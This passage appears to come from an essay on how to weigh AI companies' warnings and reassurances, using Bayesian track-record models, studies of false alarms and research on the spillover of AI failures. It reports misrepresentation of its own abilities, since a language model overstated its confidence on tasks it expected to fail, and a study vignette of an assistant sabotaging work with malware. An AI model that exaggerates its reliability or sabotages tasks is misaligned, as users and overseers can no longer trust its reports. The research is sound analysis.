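A jump from 10 to 60 percent would need a lot of evidence, and few sources have a record long enough to supply it. Statisticians often handle small samples by treating an initial opinion as a number of cases already observed. Someone who expects a miss rate of 10 percent, and holds that opinion about as firmly as if they had seen ten dangerous systems, one missed and nine caught, has a Beta(1, 9) prior.

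The person adds new cases to the imaginary ones, which here contain one miss in ten. If the company then misses three out of five dangerous releases, the total is four misses in fifteen cases, and the estimated miss rate rises from 10 to 27 percent. With a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, a warning now raises belief in danger to 45 percent, compared with 50 before, so the company's warnings have lost very little credibility. A reassurance now lowers that belief to 3.2 percent, compared with 1.2 before, so the risk that remains after a reassurance has nearly tripled.

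The result depends heavily on how firmly the person held the initial opinion. Someone who also expected a miss rate of 10 percent, but gave that expectation the weight of only one imaginary case, should move to 52 percent after the same five releases. A person with the Beta(1, 9) prior would need 13 misses in a row to pass 60 percent. No neutral method exists for choosing between these starting points, so reasonable people can disagree about how much five cases prove.

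The count should also include the dangers that the company caught, which outsiders rarely learn about. If the company missed three dangers out of 30 instead of three out of five, the estimate should stay at 10 percent.

Estimating a company's false-alarm rate requires a separate count of harmless systems and what the company said about them. Missed harms don't affect this rate. The false-alarm rate distinguishes a source that is reluctant to warn from one that cannot tell harmful systems from harmless ones, but AI companies have supplied very few clear cases for estimating it. GPT-2 is a debatable case, and warnings of catastrophe that gave no date cannot yet be counted as either correct or false.

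Adding up cases this way also assumes they are alike. A company could be bad at predicting whether a chatbot will flatter its users but good at predicting whether a superintelligence will escape human control, even though both involve foreseeing what a model will do. One rough remedy is to give less weight to less similar cases. If each of the five releases counts as a quarter of a case, the miss rate rises only to 16 percent. But nobody can measure how similar the cases are, so a quarter is little more than a guess.

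A source's reliability can also change. If OpenAI has kept its 2025 promise to let concerns about a model's behaviour block launches, its current miss rate is probably lower than its earlier record suggests. Online rating systems often account for change by giving older outcomes less weight. In one such scheme, the newest outcome makes up a tenth of the score and the weight of every earlier outcome shrinks by a tenth, so an outcome from ten steps earlier has about a third of the newest one's weight. This works for a seller with thousands of sales, but it discards much of the limited evidence about a company with five relevant releases.

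Engineers who assess self-driving cars have the same difficulty whenever the software is updated, because the safe miles were driven on the old version. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes methods for applying evidence of safe operation to a changed system, but they require assuming that the change was an improvement. An outsider applying OpenAI's past record to its next model needs a similar assumption and usually has less information to defend it.

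### Judging the source by the claim

Counting how often someone has been right works only when people can check the claims, and they can't yet check Altman and Brockman's warning about superintelligence. Many people who hear the warning will trust the speakers more or less depending on how plausible it sounds.

In *Bayesian Epistemology*, the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann (2003) offer a simple model of this. The listener thinks the source is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser, whose statements have no connection with the truth. Suppose the listener is 80 percent confident that a company is reliable, and assumes that otherwise it chooses what to say by tossing a coin. That gives the company miss and false-alarm rates of 10 percent each, the same as the trusted source.

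A warning still raises the listener's belief in the danger from 10 to 50 percent, but it also lowers their confidence in the company from 80 to 44 percent. Of the 180 warnings the listener would expect over 1,000 systems, 80 come from the company being reliable and 100 from the coin. A reassurance raises confidence in the company to 88 percent, merely because it agrees with what the listener already thought.

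A company can lose trust by warning of something unlikely before anyone knows whether the warning is true. Something like this may have happened with GPT-2, when researchers accused OpenAI of seeking attention before anyone could have found out how people would misuse the model.

If a second, equally trustworthy and independent source gives the same warning, belief in the danger rises to 90 percent and confidence in the first source returns to 80 percent. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch found that people's trust in a source of unlikely claims also falls at first and recovers with further reports. AI companies hire each other's staff and read each other's research, so a second source in AI often isn't independent, and its agreement should restore less trust.

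The model overstates how much a failure should lower belief because it assumes that a reliable source is never wrong. A single proven mistake would show that the source is a randomiser, making its later claims worthless. By that standard, the GPT-4o update that flattered users would alone have ended OpenAI's credibility.

The philosopher Erik Olsson avoids this by letting reliability take any value from always right to always wrong, so a mistake shifts the listener's estimate without settling how reliable the source is. However, Olsson's model uses one number for the source's reliability on both kinds of claim, which forces the source's miss rate and false-alarm rate to be equal. The model therefore cannot represent a source that misses many dangers and almost never raises a false alarm. Bovens and Hartmann's model can, by weighting the coin. The reluctant source in the table is equivalent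 to one that has a 38 percent chance of being reliable and otherwise says "safe" about 97 percent of the time.

Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, used computer simulations to test whether it helps to adjust trust in a source according to the plausibility of its reports. Each simulated listener started with about two-thirds confidence in the source and heard ten reports about whether a claim was true. Some listeners revised their trust after every report, following either Bovens and Hartmann's model or Olsson's, while others kept it fixed. When the listeners had no prior knowledge of how often such claims were true, those who kept their trust fixed ended up with beliefs almost as accurate as those of listeners who revised it.

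None of those listeners could recognise a source that consistently said the opposite of the truth. When they started out trusting it a little, its consistency made it seem more reliable. Giving the listeners the true frequency of such claims improved their estimates of the source, but did comparatively little to make their beliefs more accurate. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model solves the problem without a record of similar past predictions with known outcomes.

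There is good reason not to trust a company less merely because its warning sounds far-fetched. The listener's sense of what is far-fetched may be wrong, and a listener who distrusts the company because of the warning, then dismisses the warning because they distrust the company, counts the same opinion twice.

### When a source manages its record

So far this section has treated the source's error rates as fixed, like those of a medical test, but companies know that people are watching. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) studies someone who must decide whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. In its models, the other person becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, so even a person with bad motives has a reason to behave well for a time. Sobel also describes when it is worthwhile to "cash in" on the resulting reputation. As Bils, Judd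 and Smith (2024) put it, trust-building typically comes before exploitation.

A dishonest company that is waiting for a more valuable chance to deceive may have the same early record as an honest one. If both would certainly have told the truth in those early cases, the record has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help tell them apart. A good record on small claims is especially weak evidence about a claim on which a company's most valuable product depends, because deception would be most profitable there. The Beta method doesn't account for this because it counts every accurate statement equally.

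A dishonest source may not have to wait for one big opportunity to lie, because people don't discover every lie. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, model a seller of used phones whose public score counts every admitted fault but only the lies that buyers detect. Suppose a seller has 100 faulty phones, admits half of the faults and lies about the rest. If buyers detect one lie in five, the record will contain 50 honest statements and ten lies, so the score will settle at about 83 percent, although the true rate of honesty is 50 percent.

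Arcaklioglu and Eksin also asked whether such a seller should alternate between building up a good score and exploiting it. When the score adjusts slowly, alternating is no better for the seller than mixing honesty and lies to hold the score at one well-chosen level. Alternating does help when demand is seasonal. Sobel's worry may therefore apply best to companies with occasional, unusually valuable launches, while small, regular exaggerations that go undetected are the more likely problem at other companies.

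If buyers know the detection rate and treat each lie they discover as a sign of four more undetected ones, the seller gains nothing from managing the score. Nobody knows the rate for AI companies, but it may be low for omissions made in private, like Cruise's. Officials who catch one have good reason to suspect others.

Dishonesty can also pass for an honest mistake. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an AI agent that tells a user how confident it is of succeeding at a task, then earns a fee if the user gives it the task. The user doesn't know how honest or able the agent is, so an agent that admits it will probably fail looks more honest but less able.

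Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not stable in this game. If users believe the agent is honest, they will blame a failure on bad luck, so the agent can exaggerate without damaging its reputation. When the researchers put a language model in the agent's place and gave it its true chances of success, it claimed high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail.

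A company faces some constraints that this agent does not, such as lawsuits and employees who may talk to the press. But the result suggests that people should not excuse every failure as incompetence just because they used to think the company was honest. They need evidence about what the company knew at the time, which is why internal warnings matter so much in the Florida lawsuit.

### Acting on a warning that is probably wrong

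Whether a warning is probably true and whether it is worth acting on are separate questions. For the second, weather forecasters have long used the cost-loss rule, which *Predictability and economic value* traces back to work in 1922. A precaution that costs C and would prevent a loss of L is worth taking when the probability of the danger is greater than C/L.

Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the rule to Aesop's fable. They suppose that six villagers each spend an hour, worth $10, responding to the shepherd boy, and that a wolf would eat three sheep worth $200 each. Responding costs $60 and could save $600, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 percent. Up to nine in ten of his warnings could then be false and the villagers would still be right to respond, but in the fable they stop after two or three false alarms.

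Among the sources in the table whose warnings should change belief at all, the one that raises false alarms has the weakest warnings, which raise belief in danger only from 10 to 17 percent. But suppose the danger would cause $100 million of damage and a precaution against it costs $15 million. Before the warning, the expected damage is $10 million, so the precaution isn't worth the money. After the warning, the expected damage is about $17 million, so people should take the precaution even though the warning is probably false and its source has a bad record.

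The rule also shows how past failures weaken a source's reassurances. If the precaution costs only $5 million, people should normally take it, because the initial 10 percent risk is enough to justify the expense. A reassurance from the trusted source would lower their estimate of the risk to 1.2 percent, so they could skip the precaution. The same reassurance from a source that has missed many harms would lower the estimate only to 6.9 percent, so they should still take the precaution. They should also take it if the source cannot tell dangerous systems from safe ones, because its reassurance would leave the estimate at 10 percent.

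These figures assume that the precaution works completely. If it prevents only half the damage, the $15 million precaution is no longer worth taking at 17 percent. The rule is even harder to apply to superintelligence. If the possible loss is the end of civilisation, C divided by L is close to zero for almost any precaution, so even a very unconvincing warning seems to justify taking it. The decision then depends on three things for which nobody has good estimates: how likely the catastrophe is, how well the precaution would work, and what new dangers it might create, such as giving the lead to a less careful rival.

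Roulston and Smith then ask what a forecaster should do if people stop listening after false alarms. In the simplest version of their model, the share of people who respond equals the probability at which the forecaster starts issuing warnings, so a forecaster who warns at 30 percent gets a response from 30 percent of people. If protecting oneself costs very little compared with the possible loss, the best threshold is about 58 percent, although fully rational listeners would want warnings at much lower probabilities. The British severe weather service used a threshold of 60 percent for its early warnings.

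A source that behaves this way will miss many dangers and look reluctant to warn, even if its only aim is to keep people listening. The benefit of holding back warnings depends on the kind of danger, though. In Roulston and Smith's model, holding back reduces the expected cost by less than 5 percent when confident forecasts of an event are rare and people have little patience with false alarms. Someone warning about an AI catastrophe is probably closer to that situation. Roulston and Smith had to assume how quickly people lose patience, because researchers understood little about how false alarms affect the response to later warnings.

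## How do people react to missed harms and false alarms?

Roulston and Smith had to guess how quickly people stop listening after false alarms. Other researchers have tried to measure this, mostly with weather warnings and machine alarms. Psychologists have also studied how bad news of any kind affects trust in the people who manage a risk. Together, these studies give some idea of whether the public responds to a bad record as it should under the probability model.

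### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that trust usually builds slowly and that a single mishap can destroy it. He and his colleagues had asked people how much each of 45 items of good or bad news would raise or lower trust in the managers of an imaginary nuclear power plant. Respondents had to judge each item as though it were the only one, according to Slovic (1998), in *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992*. Bad news lowered trust more than good news raised it.

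This asymmetry need not be a bias, because the Beta method produces it too. Someone with the Beta(1, 9) prior expects a company to miss one danger in ten. If the company misses the next one, the estimated miss rate should rise from 10 to 18 percent. If it catches the next one, the estimate should fall only to 9 percent. A trusted source's failures change the estimate more than its successes do because people already expected it to do well.

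Someone who distrusts a source and expects nine misses in ten should learn little from another miss and much more from a catch. People don't seem to behave this way. *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) reports a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Many Britons already disliked such food, yet bad news still affected trust more than good news did.

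One explanation is that people tend to trust news that fits their existing attitudes more than news that conflicts with them, as Eiser and White (2006) conclude in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*. Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, also found in two surveys that people's initial trust mattered as well as whether the news was good or bad. A person who dislikes a company may therefore not believe news that it has improved.

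Some of that resistance is reasonable, since good news about a company often comes from the company. But it makes a bad reputation harder to escape than the Beta method implies, because that method assumes people accept each new case as fact. In Eiser and White's surveys about mobile phones and the redevelopment of old industrial land, business and government were among the least trusted sources. AI companies and their regulators may start with the same disadvantage.

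Slovic's good and bad news items also weren't equally informative. One good item said that the plant kept good records of its operations and fuel shipments. The matching bad item said that the record keeping "is found to be poor", which suggests that somebody had checked. The result of a check deserves more weight than an assertion, whether the news is good or bad.

White and Eiser (2005), in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, predicted that the asymmetry would be weaker for news about policies than for news about particular events. Eiser and White later reported that good and bad policies both affected trust more than single events did. They reasoned that a policy is more informative because it covers many cases. On this view, a company that changed how it tested every model could regain more trust than Slovic's results suggest, if people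 believed the change was real.

### When the alarm sounds and when it is silent

Missed harms and false alarms should reduce the credibility of different claims. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define compliance as the tendency to act when an alarm calls for it, and reliance as the tendency not to act while the alarm is silent. Acting on a company's warning is a kind of compliance, and using its product because the company has given no warning is a kind of reliance.

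In principle, false alarms should reduce compliance (acting when an alarm sounds), and misses should reduce reliance (assuming it is safe when the alarm is quiet). Someone whose smoke detector goes off whenever they make toast should look for a fire before leaving the house, but can sleep without worry while it is quiet. Someone whose detector often misses fires should leave as soon as it sounds, and should also check the kitchen before bed.

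*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students at the University of Illinois. They used a joystick to keep a ball from drifting to the edge of a box while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, which failed in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no help, a second had a perfect automatic alarm, a third had one that gave 32 false alarms, and a fourth had one that missed 32 failures. The researchers told students with a faulty alarm which kind of mistake to expect.

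| Alarm | Share of alarms that were right | Share of silences that were right | Time to respond to a real failure when the alarm sounded | Accuracy at spotting failures (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.91 seconds (no alarm) | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 0.41 seconds | 3.20 |
| Misses failures | 100% | 56% | 0.37 seconds | 2.61 |
| Gives false alarms | 56% | 100% | 1.69 seconds | 2.04 |

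The behavior of the students whose alarm missed failures largely matched the probability model's recommendations. When the alarm sounded, they responded as quickly as the students with a perfect alarm. When it was silent, they kept checking the gauge and caught 95 percent of the failures it missed. Checking the gauge made them somewhat less accurate with the joystick.

The students who heard false alarms were slower to respond, which was sensible. But they also kept checking the gauge while the alarm was silent, even though it never missed a failure. Before anything had gone wrong in a trial, their average joystick error was 243 on the experiment's scale, compared with 131 or less for students with a perfect alarm or no alarm. Students whose alarm missed failures averaged 182, but the difference between 182 and 243 could have been due to chance. The students who heard false alarms were also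 worse at spotting failures than those with no alarm.

This clearly departs from the model. In the earlier worked example, raising a company's false-alarm rate from 10 to 50 percent left its reassurances nearly as informative as before. The students seem to have concluded that an alarm with one kind of fault was bad in general. Dixon and colleagues suggest this may be because a false alarm is obvious and annoying, while people may not notice a miss until the trial ends, if at all.

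AI companies' missed harms are more noticeable than their false alarms. If the students were reacting to how noticeable the mistakes were, the public may make the opposite error and hold missed harms against a company's warnings more than it should. This is a guess based on an experiment with no more than eight students in each group. The students also knew what kind of mistake to expect, which people who hear a company's warning usually don't.

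### Do false alarms make people ignore tornado warnings?

Tornado warnings are closer to the public's situation, because they come from an institution and concern a danger people can't assess for themselves. The US National Weather Service counts one of its warnings as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. About three-quarters of its warnings are false by that definition.

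The three-quarters figure is a false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that turn out to be wrong, not a false-alarm rate. Because tornadoes are rare, a forecaster can be good at telling dangerous storms from harmless ones and still have a high ratio, like the trusted source in the worked example.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared deaths and injuries from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false-alarm ratios. A one-standard-deviation rise in the ratio increased expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and expected injuries by 14 to 32 percent. They also estimate that a fall in the national ratio over those years reduced deaths by 4 to 11 percent.

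These effects are large, and death counts don't depend on people's accounts of their own behaviour. But Simmons and Sutter inferred from the casualties that people had ignored warnings, without observing whether anyone did. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways that their statistics didn't capture.

A laboratory experiment can rule out such differences. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had students decide whether to salt a town's roads on each of 60 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so by the cost-loss rule they should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20 percent. Most students also had a computer program that recommended whether to salt. LeClerc and Joslyn varied the chance of freezing at which the program recommended salting from group to group,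 which changed how often it gave false alarms and missed freezes.

| Chance of freezing at which the program recommended salting | Share of those recommendations that were false alarms | Freezes missed, out of 18 | Average trust, from 1 to 6 | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

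A compliance score of 1.00 means that students made the recommended choice no more often than students who had never seen the recommendations. The program that gave the fewest false alarms had no influence by this measure, perhaps because it missed 11 of the 18 freezes. Yet students rated it at least as trustworthy as any other program. Slovic measured only stated trust, so his results may be a poor guide to whether people would act on a warning.

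LeClerc and Joslyn's results also cast doubt on Roulston and Smith's suggestion that forecasters could keep people's attention by issuing fewer warnings. Among students who saw only the recommendation, raising the threshold from 20 to 30 percent made no significant difference to trust, compliance or decision quality. But this was a weak test, because the false-alarm ratio fell only from 64 to 60 percent.

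Telling students the chance of freezing worked better. Averaged across the four thresholds, it increased trust and compliance and cut the expected cost of a decision from $1,052 to $1,002. If a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of freezing, one mild night doesn't prove the forecast wrong. OpenAI didn't give a probability when it warned about GPT-2, which made it easier for critics to treat the warning as a confident prediction.

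### Do people know how often warnings are wrong?

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 people shortly after 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings and asked how they had responded. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have protected themselves. The researchers estimated that a ten-percentage-point increase in a county's ratio lowered the odds of taking any protective action by about 18 percent.

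That estimate is less certain than a sample of 804 makes it seem. Trainor and colleagues interviewed people from a single county for each event, so they were comparing only 17 local false-alarm ratios. The events also ranged from false alarms to violent tornadoes, and people who can see a violent tornado have more reason to shelter than people who have only a warning. Only 11 percent of the households the researchers tried to reach took part. Trainor and colleagues themselves urge "significant caution".

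In *Cry Wolf Effect*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found no evidence that false alarms made people less likely to act on tornado warnings. Their four online surveys covered about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. The share of warnings in a person's county that were false alarms did not predict whether that person had acted on a warning. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted. Perhaps people who take shelter every time are more likely to remember the times when nothing happened.

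Many of Lim and colleagues' respondents didn't seem to resent false alarms. They reported much more relief and gratitude after one than during a warning, and no more anger. After a false alarm, 58 percent said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, although 44 percent said they would be more critical of them. People can hold both attitudes, and they may not act as they say they will.

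These findings are hard to reconcile fully. Lim and colleagues may have missed an effect because their respondents' counties had such similar false alarm ratios. The average ratio was about 87 percent, and about 30 percent of respondents lived in counties where every recent warning had been false. The casualty figures still give some reason to think that false alarms do harm. But people don't stop responding to warnings as quickly as Aesop's villagers did, since many still respond where most warnings are false.

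Under the cost-loss rule, it is often right to keep responding to warnings after false alarms. A tornado is much less likely to hit a particular house than to touch down somewhere in the warned area, but going to a safe room takes only a few minutes, and staying put could be fatal.

Both surveys did find that people have little idea how often warnings are wrong. On average, Lim and colleagues' respondents guessed that 39 percent of warnings were false alarms, less than half the true figure, and their guesses did not correlate with the actual ratios in their counties. In Trainor and colleagues' interviews, 65 percent of people rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, although more than half of warnings were false alarms in most of the areas.

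This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes the public will judge a source by its track record. Tornado warnings are frequent and local, and people can often find out within an hour whether a tornado came. If people misjudge even that record so badly, they are unlikely to judge an AI company's record more accurately when its warnings are rare, vague and about the distant future.

Trainor and colleagues found that people with more trust in their local weather providers thought false alarms were less common. The interviews can't show whether the trust or the belief came first, but some people may trust a source and then assume it has a good record. Goldman's advice requires them to judge the record before trusting the source.

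People also disagree about what a false alarm is. In the same interviews, 41 percent described it as a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen, while 35 percent described it as a warning given without good cause. A few in the second group thought forecasters were lying. The same failed warning can therefore make some people doubt what the forecaster says next, while others remember it as an honest mistake.

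According to Lim and colleagues, Ripberger and colleagues (2015) found that both missed tornadoes and false alarms lowered trust in the National Weather Service and made people less willing to respond to future warnings. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, misses did not make students slower to act when the alarm sounded, but those students knew that their alarm never gave false alarms. People who hear of a missed tornado don't know whether forecasters were reluctant to warn or couldn't see the danger, so they have some reason to trust the next warning less.

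### Which AI mistakes do people take most seriously?

People sometimes judge an AI system by its own mistakes, without relying on a company or forecaster. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people then assume, as they would with a person, that a system that fails at an easy task is probably bad at harder ones too. This assumption works for humans, but an AI system can fail at tasks almost anyone can do and still succeed at tasks most people can't. ChatGPT, for example, passed a business school course in operations management but miscounted the r's in "strawberry".

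Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 school mathematics problems to ChatGPT 3.5, a much weaker system than today's. It answered 82 percent correctly, compared with 67 percent for the average person, and it did no better on the problems people found easy. The researchers then asked 911 people to predict how it would do on a problem, showed them whether it had solved a different one, and let them revise their prediction. Another 222 people did the same for a randomly chosen human.

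People expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems humans find hard, though less strongly than they expected it of another person. They also lowered their predictions of its performance more when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one. This was a mistake, because ChatGPT failing an easy problem was no more informative than it failing a hard one.

Experience didn't fully correct this. In another experiment, 117 people made 60 choices between ChatGPT and a human, and saw after each choice whether their pick had succeeded. The best policy was to use humans for the easy problems and ChatGPT for the hard ones. When ChatGPT had a name and typed out its answers like a person, 34 percent of people ended up choosing it for everything, compared with 15 percent when the researchers presented it as an impersonal "black box". The rule can therefore produce too much trust as well as too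 little, since people who see an AI system solve hard problems may assume it can also handle easy ones.

The most realistic experiment involved Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and parenting. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents real but useless answers from Dewey. Half saw mistakes a person might make, comparable to answering a question about which car seat to buy with advice on where in the car to install it. The rest saw stranger mistakes, comparable to answering the same question with advice about baby food.

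Parents rated the chatbot Dewey's stranger mistakes and its more human ones as equally useless, but the stranger ones reduced trust by 75 percent more. Afterwards, 39 percent of the people who had seen the stranger mistakes chose to receive a link to Dewey instead of a link to parenting articles, compared with 49 percent of those who had seen the more human ones. Only 1.3 percent of the first group and 3.3 percent of the second went on to use it. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so the people put off by a few strange mistakes were avoiding a good source of advice.

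Dreyfuss and Raux studied whether people would use an AI system, not whether they would believe a warning about one, but the same habit could affect warnings. Someone who sees a chatbot miscount the letters in a word may conclude that AI is too stupid to be dangerous and dismiss its maker's warning as hype. That would be a mistake, because miscounting letters is weak evidence about whether the system could, for example, help someone break into a computer network.

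## Does one failure count against other systems, companies and agencies?

The parents who saw Dewey's strangest mistakes trusted Dewey less. A failure can also reduce trust in systems, companies or agencies that had no part in it. Researchers call this spillover. If spillover is strong, people trust Anthropic's products less when ChatGPT flatters its users, and they trust a well-run benefits office less because of MiDAS.

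### How far do AI failures spread?

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered experiments on failures of government AI, with 3,724 participants. In one, 205 people read a news article about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy. The state had cut her home care from 56 hours a week to 32 without explanation. Half the participants read that an algorithm had calculated the new hours, which was true, and half read that a person had. They then rated how likely it was that another algorithm, or another person, would get such calculations wrong in Kentucky. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

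A representative sample of 300 Americans showed a similar gap after reading about errors in British welfare payments. So did 202 people who worked or had trained in computing or high technology. This group read about a couple whom MiDAS had falsely accused of fraud, and rated the chance of the same error in their own state. In a later experiment, people who did well on a 16-question test about AI generalised as much as people who did badly, so knowing about AI didn't seem to help.

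Longoni and colleagues' explanation is that algorithms seem more alike than people do. When they asked 502 people how similar the algorithms doing such work across the country were, the answers averaged 5.60 out of 7, compared with 4.46 for people doing the same work. They then tested the explanation by telling some participants that different contractors had trained each state's algorithms, so the algorithms had very little in common. In a separate experiment, they told some participants that a person would make the final decision with the algorithm's help.

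| What people learned about the next state's decisions | Expected failure of another algorithm (1 to 7) | Expected failure of another person (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Variety experiment: nothing about variety | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| Variety experiment: members of the group have little in common | 4.64 | 4.45 |
| Oversight experiment: the algorithm or person decides alone | 5.39 | 4.60 |
| Oversight experiment: the algorithm assists a person who decides | 4.30 | – |

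Each piece of information removed the gap. But the description of the algorithms' variety nearly gave people the conclusion, and any company could make the same claim about its own product, true or not. People may also have trusted human oversight too much, since Michigan had to reverse almost half of the MiDAS fraud findings that an investigator had handled.

Spillover also affected what people said they would do. In one experiment, some parents read about an algorithm miscalculating family benefits in Michigan, and others read about a human error. Each group then said how willing they would be to apply for such benefits in their own state, the first from an algorithm and the second from a person. The first group was less willing. In another experiment, participants read that a county police department's algorithm for preventing child abuse had failed, then rated how much they would trust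 Rhode Island's police if they used such an algorithm too. Their ratings averaged 2.52 out of 7, compared with 4.02 among people who had read about a human failure and a human replacement.

These experiments compare AI failures with human failures, and Longoni and colleagues don't report a control group that read about no failure. The experiments therefore show that people generalize more from AI failures than from human ones, but not how much an AI failure reduces trust overall. Some participants may also have thought algorithms were bad at this work before they read anything. That can't easily explain the whole gap, because a general dislike of algorithms should have persisted when participants were told that algorithms vary.

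### Do people judge all AI by one system?

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) did include a comparison case without a failure. In the study, 720 people read about a chatbot or a human assistant at work. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. In the other, the assistant installed ordinary software and did the job. Participants then rated how likely chatbots or human assistants in general were to behave badly, for example by breaking the law after someone in authority had told them not to.

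On a scale from 1 to 7, the bad behaviour raised the average rating from 2.74 to 3.93 for chatbots and from 2.67 to 3.49 for human assistants. The rise was larger for chatbots, but the difference could have been due to chance. Manoli and colleagues consider this "in tension with" Longoni and colleagues' results. One possible reason is that people see personal assistants as a fairly uniform group too.

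Their second experiment, with 684 people, named the assistant Ezal and asked about AIs and humans in general. When Ezal was an AI, its misconduct raised the rating of all AIs from 2.51 to 3.61. When Ezal was human, the rating of all humans rose only slightly, from 4.05 to 4.15.

"Double standard" is a slightly misleading name for this. Even after reading about the AI's misconduct, people thought AIs were less likely than humans to behave badly. They changed their minds more about AIs, but they also had much less experience of AIs than of humans. The Beta method would give a similar result, since almost everyone has met enough bad humans for one more to make little difference. Manoli and colleagues themselves suggest that inexperience with AI may be part of the explanation.

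Later work mostly supports the original finding. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in different settings for *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, and again found that people generalised AI errors more widely than comparable human errors. They attribute this to AI seeming inflexible and unable to learn from its mistakes. This is compatible with Longoni and colleagues' explanation, since people may think all algorithms share this inability to learn.

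*One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) looked at spillover between algorithms for unrelated tasks. It found that seeing one algorithm perform badly made people less willing to use the others, according to *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026). Researchers therefore largely agree that spillover happens, but they are less sure that it always affects AI more than it affects people.

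### When is spillover justified?

One system's failure should count against another if both are exposed to whatever caused it, not merely because both are called AI. The cause might be a training method, a commercial pressure or a regulator that checks too little.

OpenAI's flattering update justifies some doubt about other companies' systems, because OpenAI blamed it partly on training with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Any other company that trains on such ratings may run into the same problem.

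Some invented numbers show how much difference this could make. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that training on ratings tends to produce flattery. If it does, 80 percent of models trained that way will flatter their users, and if it doesn't, 5 percent will. Once OpenAI's model has flattered its users, the chance that the method tends to produce flattery rises from 20 to 80 percent, and the chance that a rival's model trained on ratings will flatter users rises from 20 to 65 percent. If the rival doesn't train on ratings, its chance stays at 5 percent.

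Outsiders often don't know how a company trains its models. Someone who thinks the rival is equally likely to use ratings or not should raise their estimate from 12.5 to 35 percent, which is still a large change. The increase should be smaller if the fault came mainly from OpenAI's particular combination of updates, as the company's account partly suggests.

The Cruise crash is a poor reason to doubt software that calculates benefits. The car failed to detect a person underneath it, while benefits software has no sensors and doesn't need to detect anyone. Even if people describe both systems as AI in the same terms, their failures could have no cause in common.

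But Cruise's incomplete reporting does justify some distrust beyond Cruise. If California's regulators rely on other driverless car companies' own reports in the same way, their approval of those companies' cars deserves less trust too, even if the cars have much better sensors.

By this test, people who read about MiDAS and doubted their own state's software weren't necessarily unreasonable. Longoni and colleagues point out that government AI systems are unlikely to be similar, because agencies either build their own or hire different contractors. That is a good reason not to assume that another state's software has the same bug. But Michigan's agency collected far more money as the accusations increased. Another agency that keeps the penalties it imposes would have a similar reason not to check its fraud findings closely, whether software or clerks produced them.

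### How much do AI systems have in common?

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, may be more alike than one would expect of products from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. If they had chosen among the three wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 33 percent of the time.

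Random choice is a weak baseline, because almost everyone finds some wrong answers more tempting than others. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) offers a comparison with humans. It reports how closely the errors of three companies' models matched when they forecast the answers to 568 questions. The average correlation was 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

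Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company made more similar mistakes. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A careful company's model may therefore share more faults with its rivals' best models than people would expect from its marketing.

They also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of the applicants got no interviews. If the employers had ranked people at random, almost everyone would have got at least one. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so the models weren't necessarily wrong about all of them. But an employer that discovers its model rejects good applicants has reason to suspect other employers' models too.

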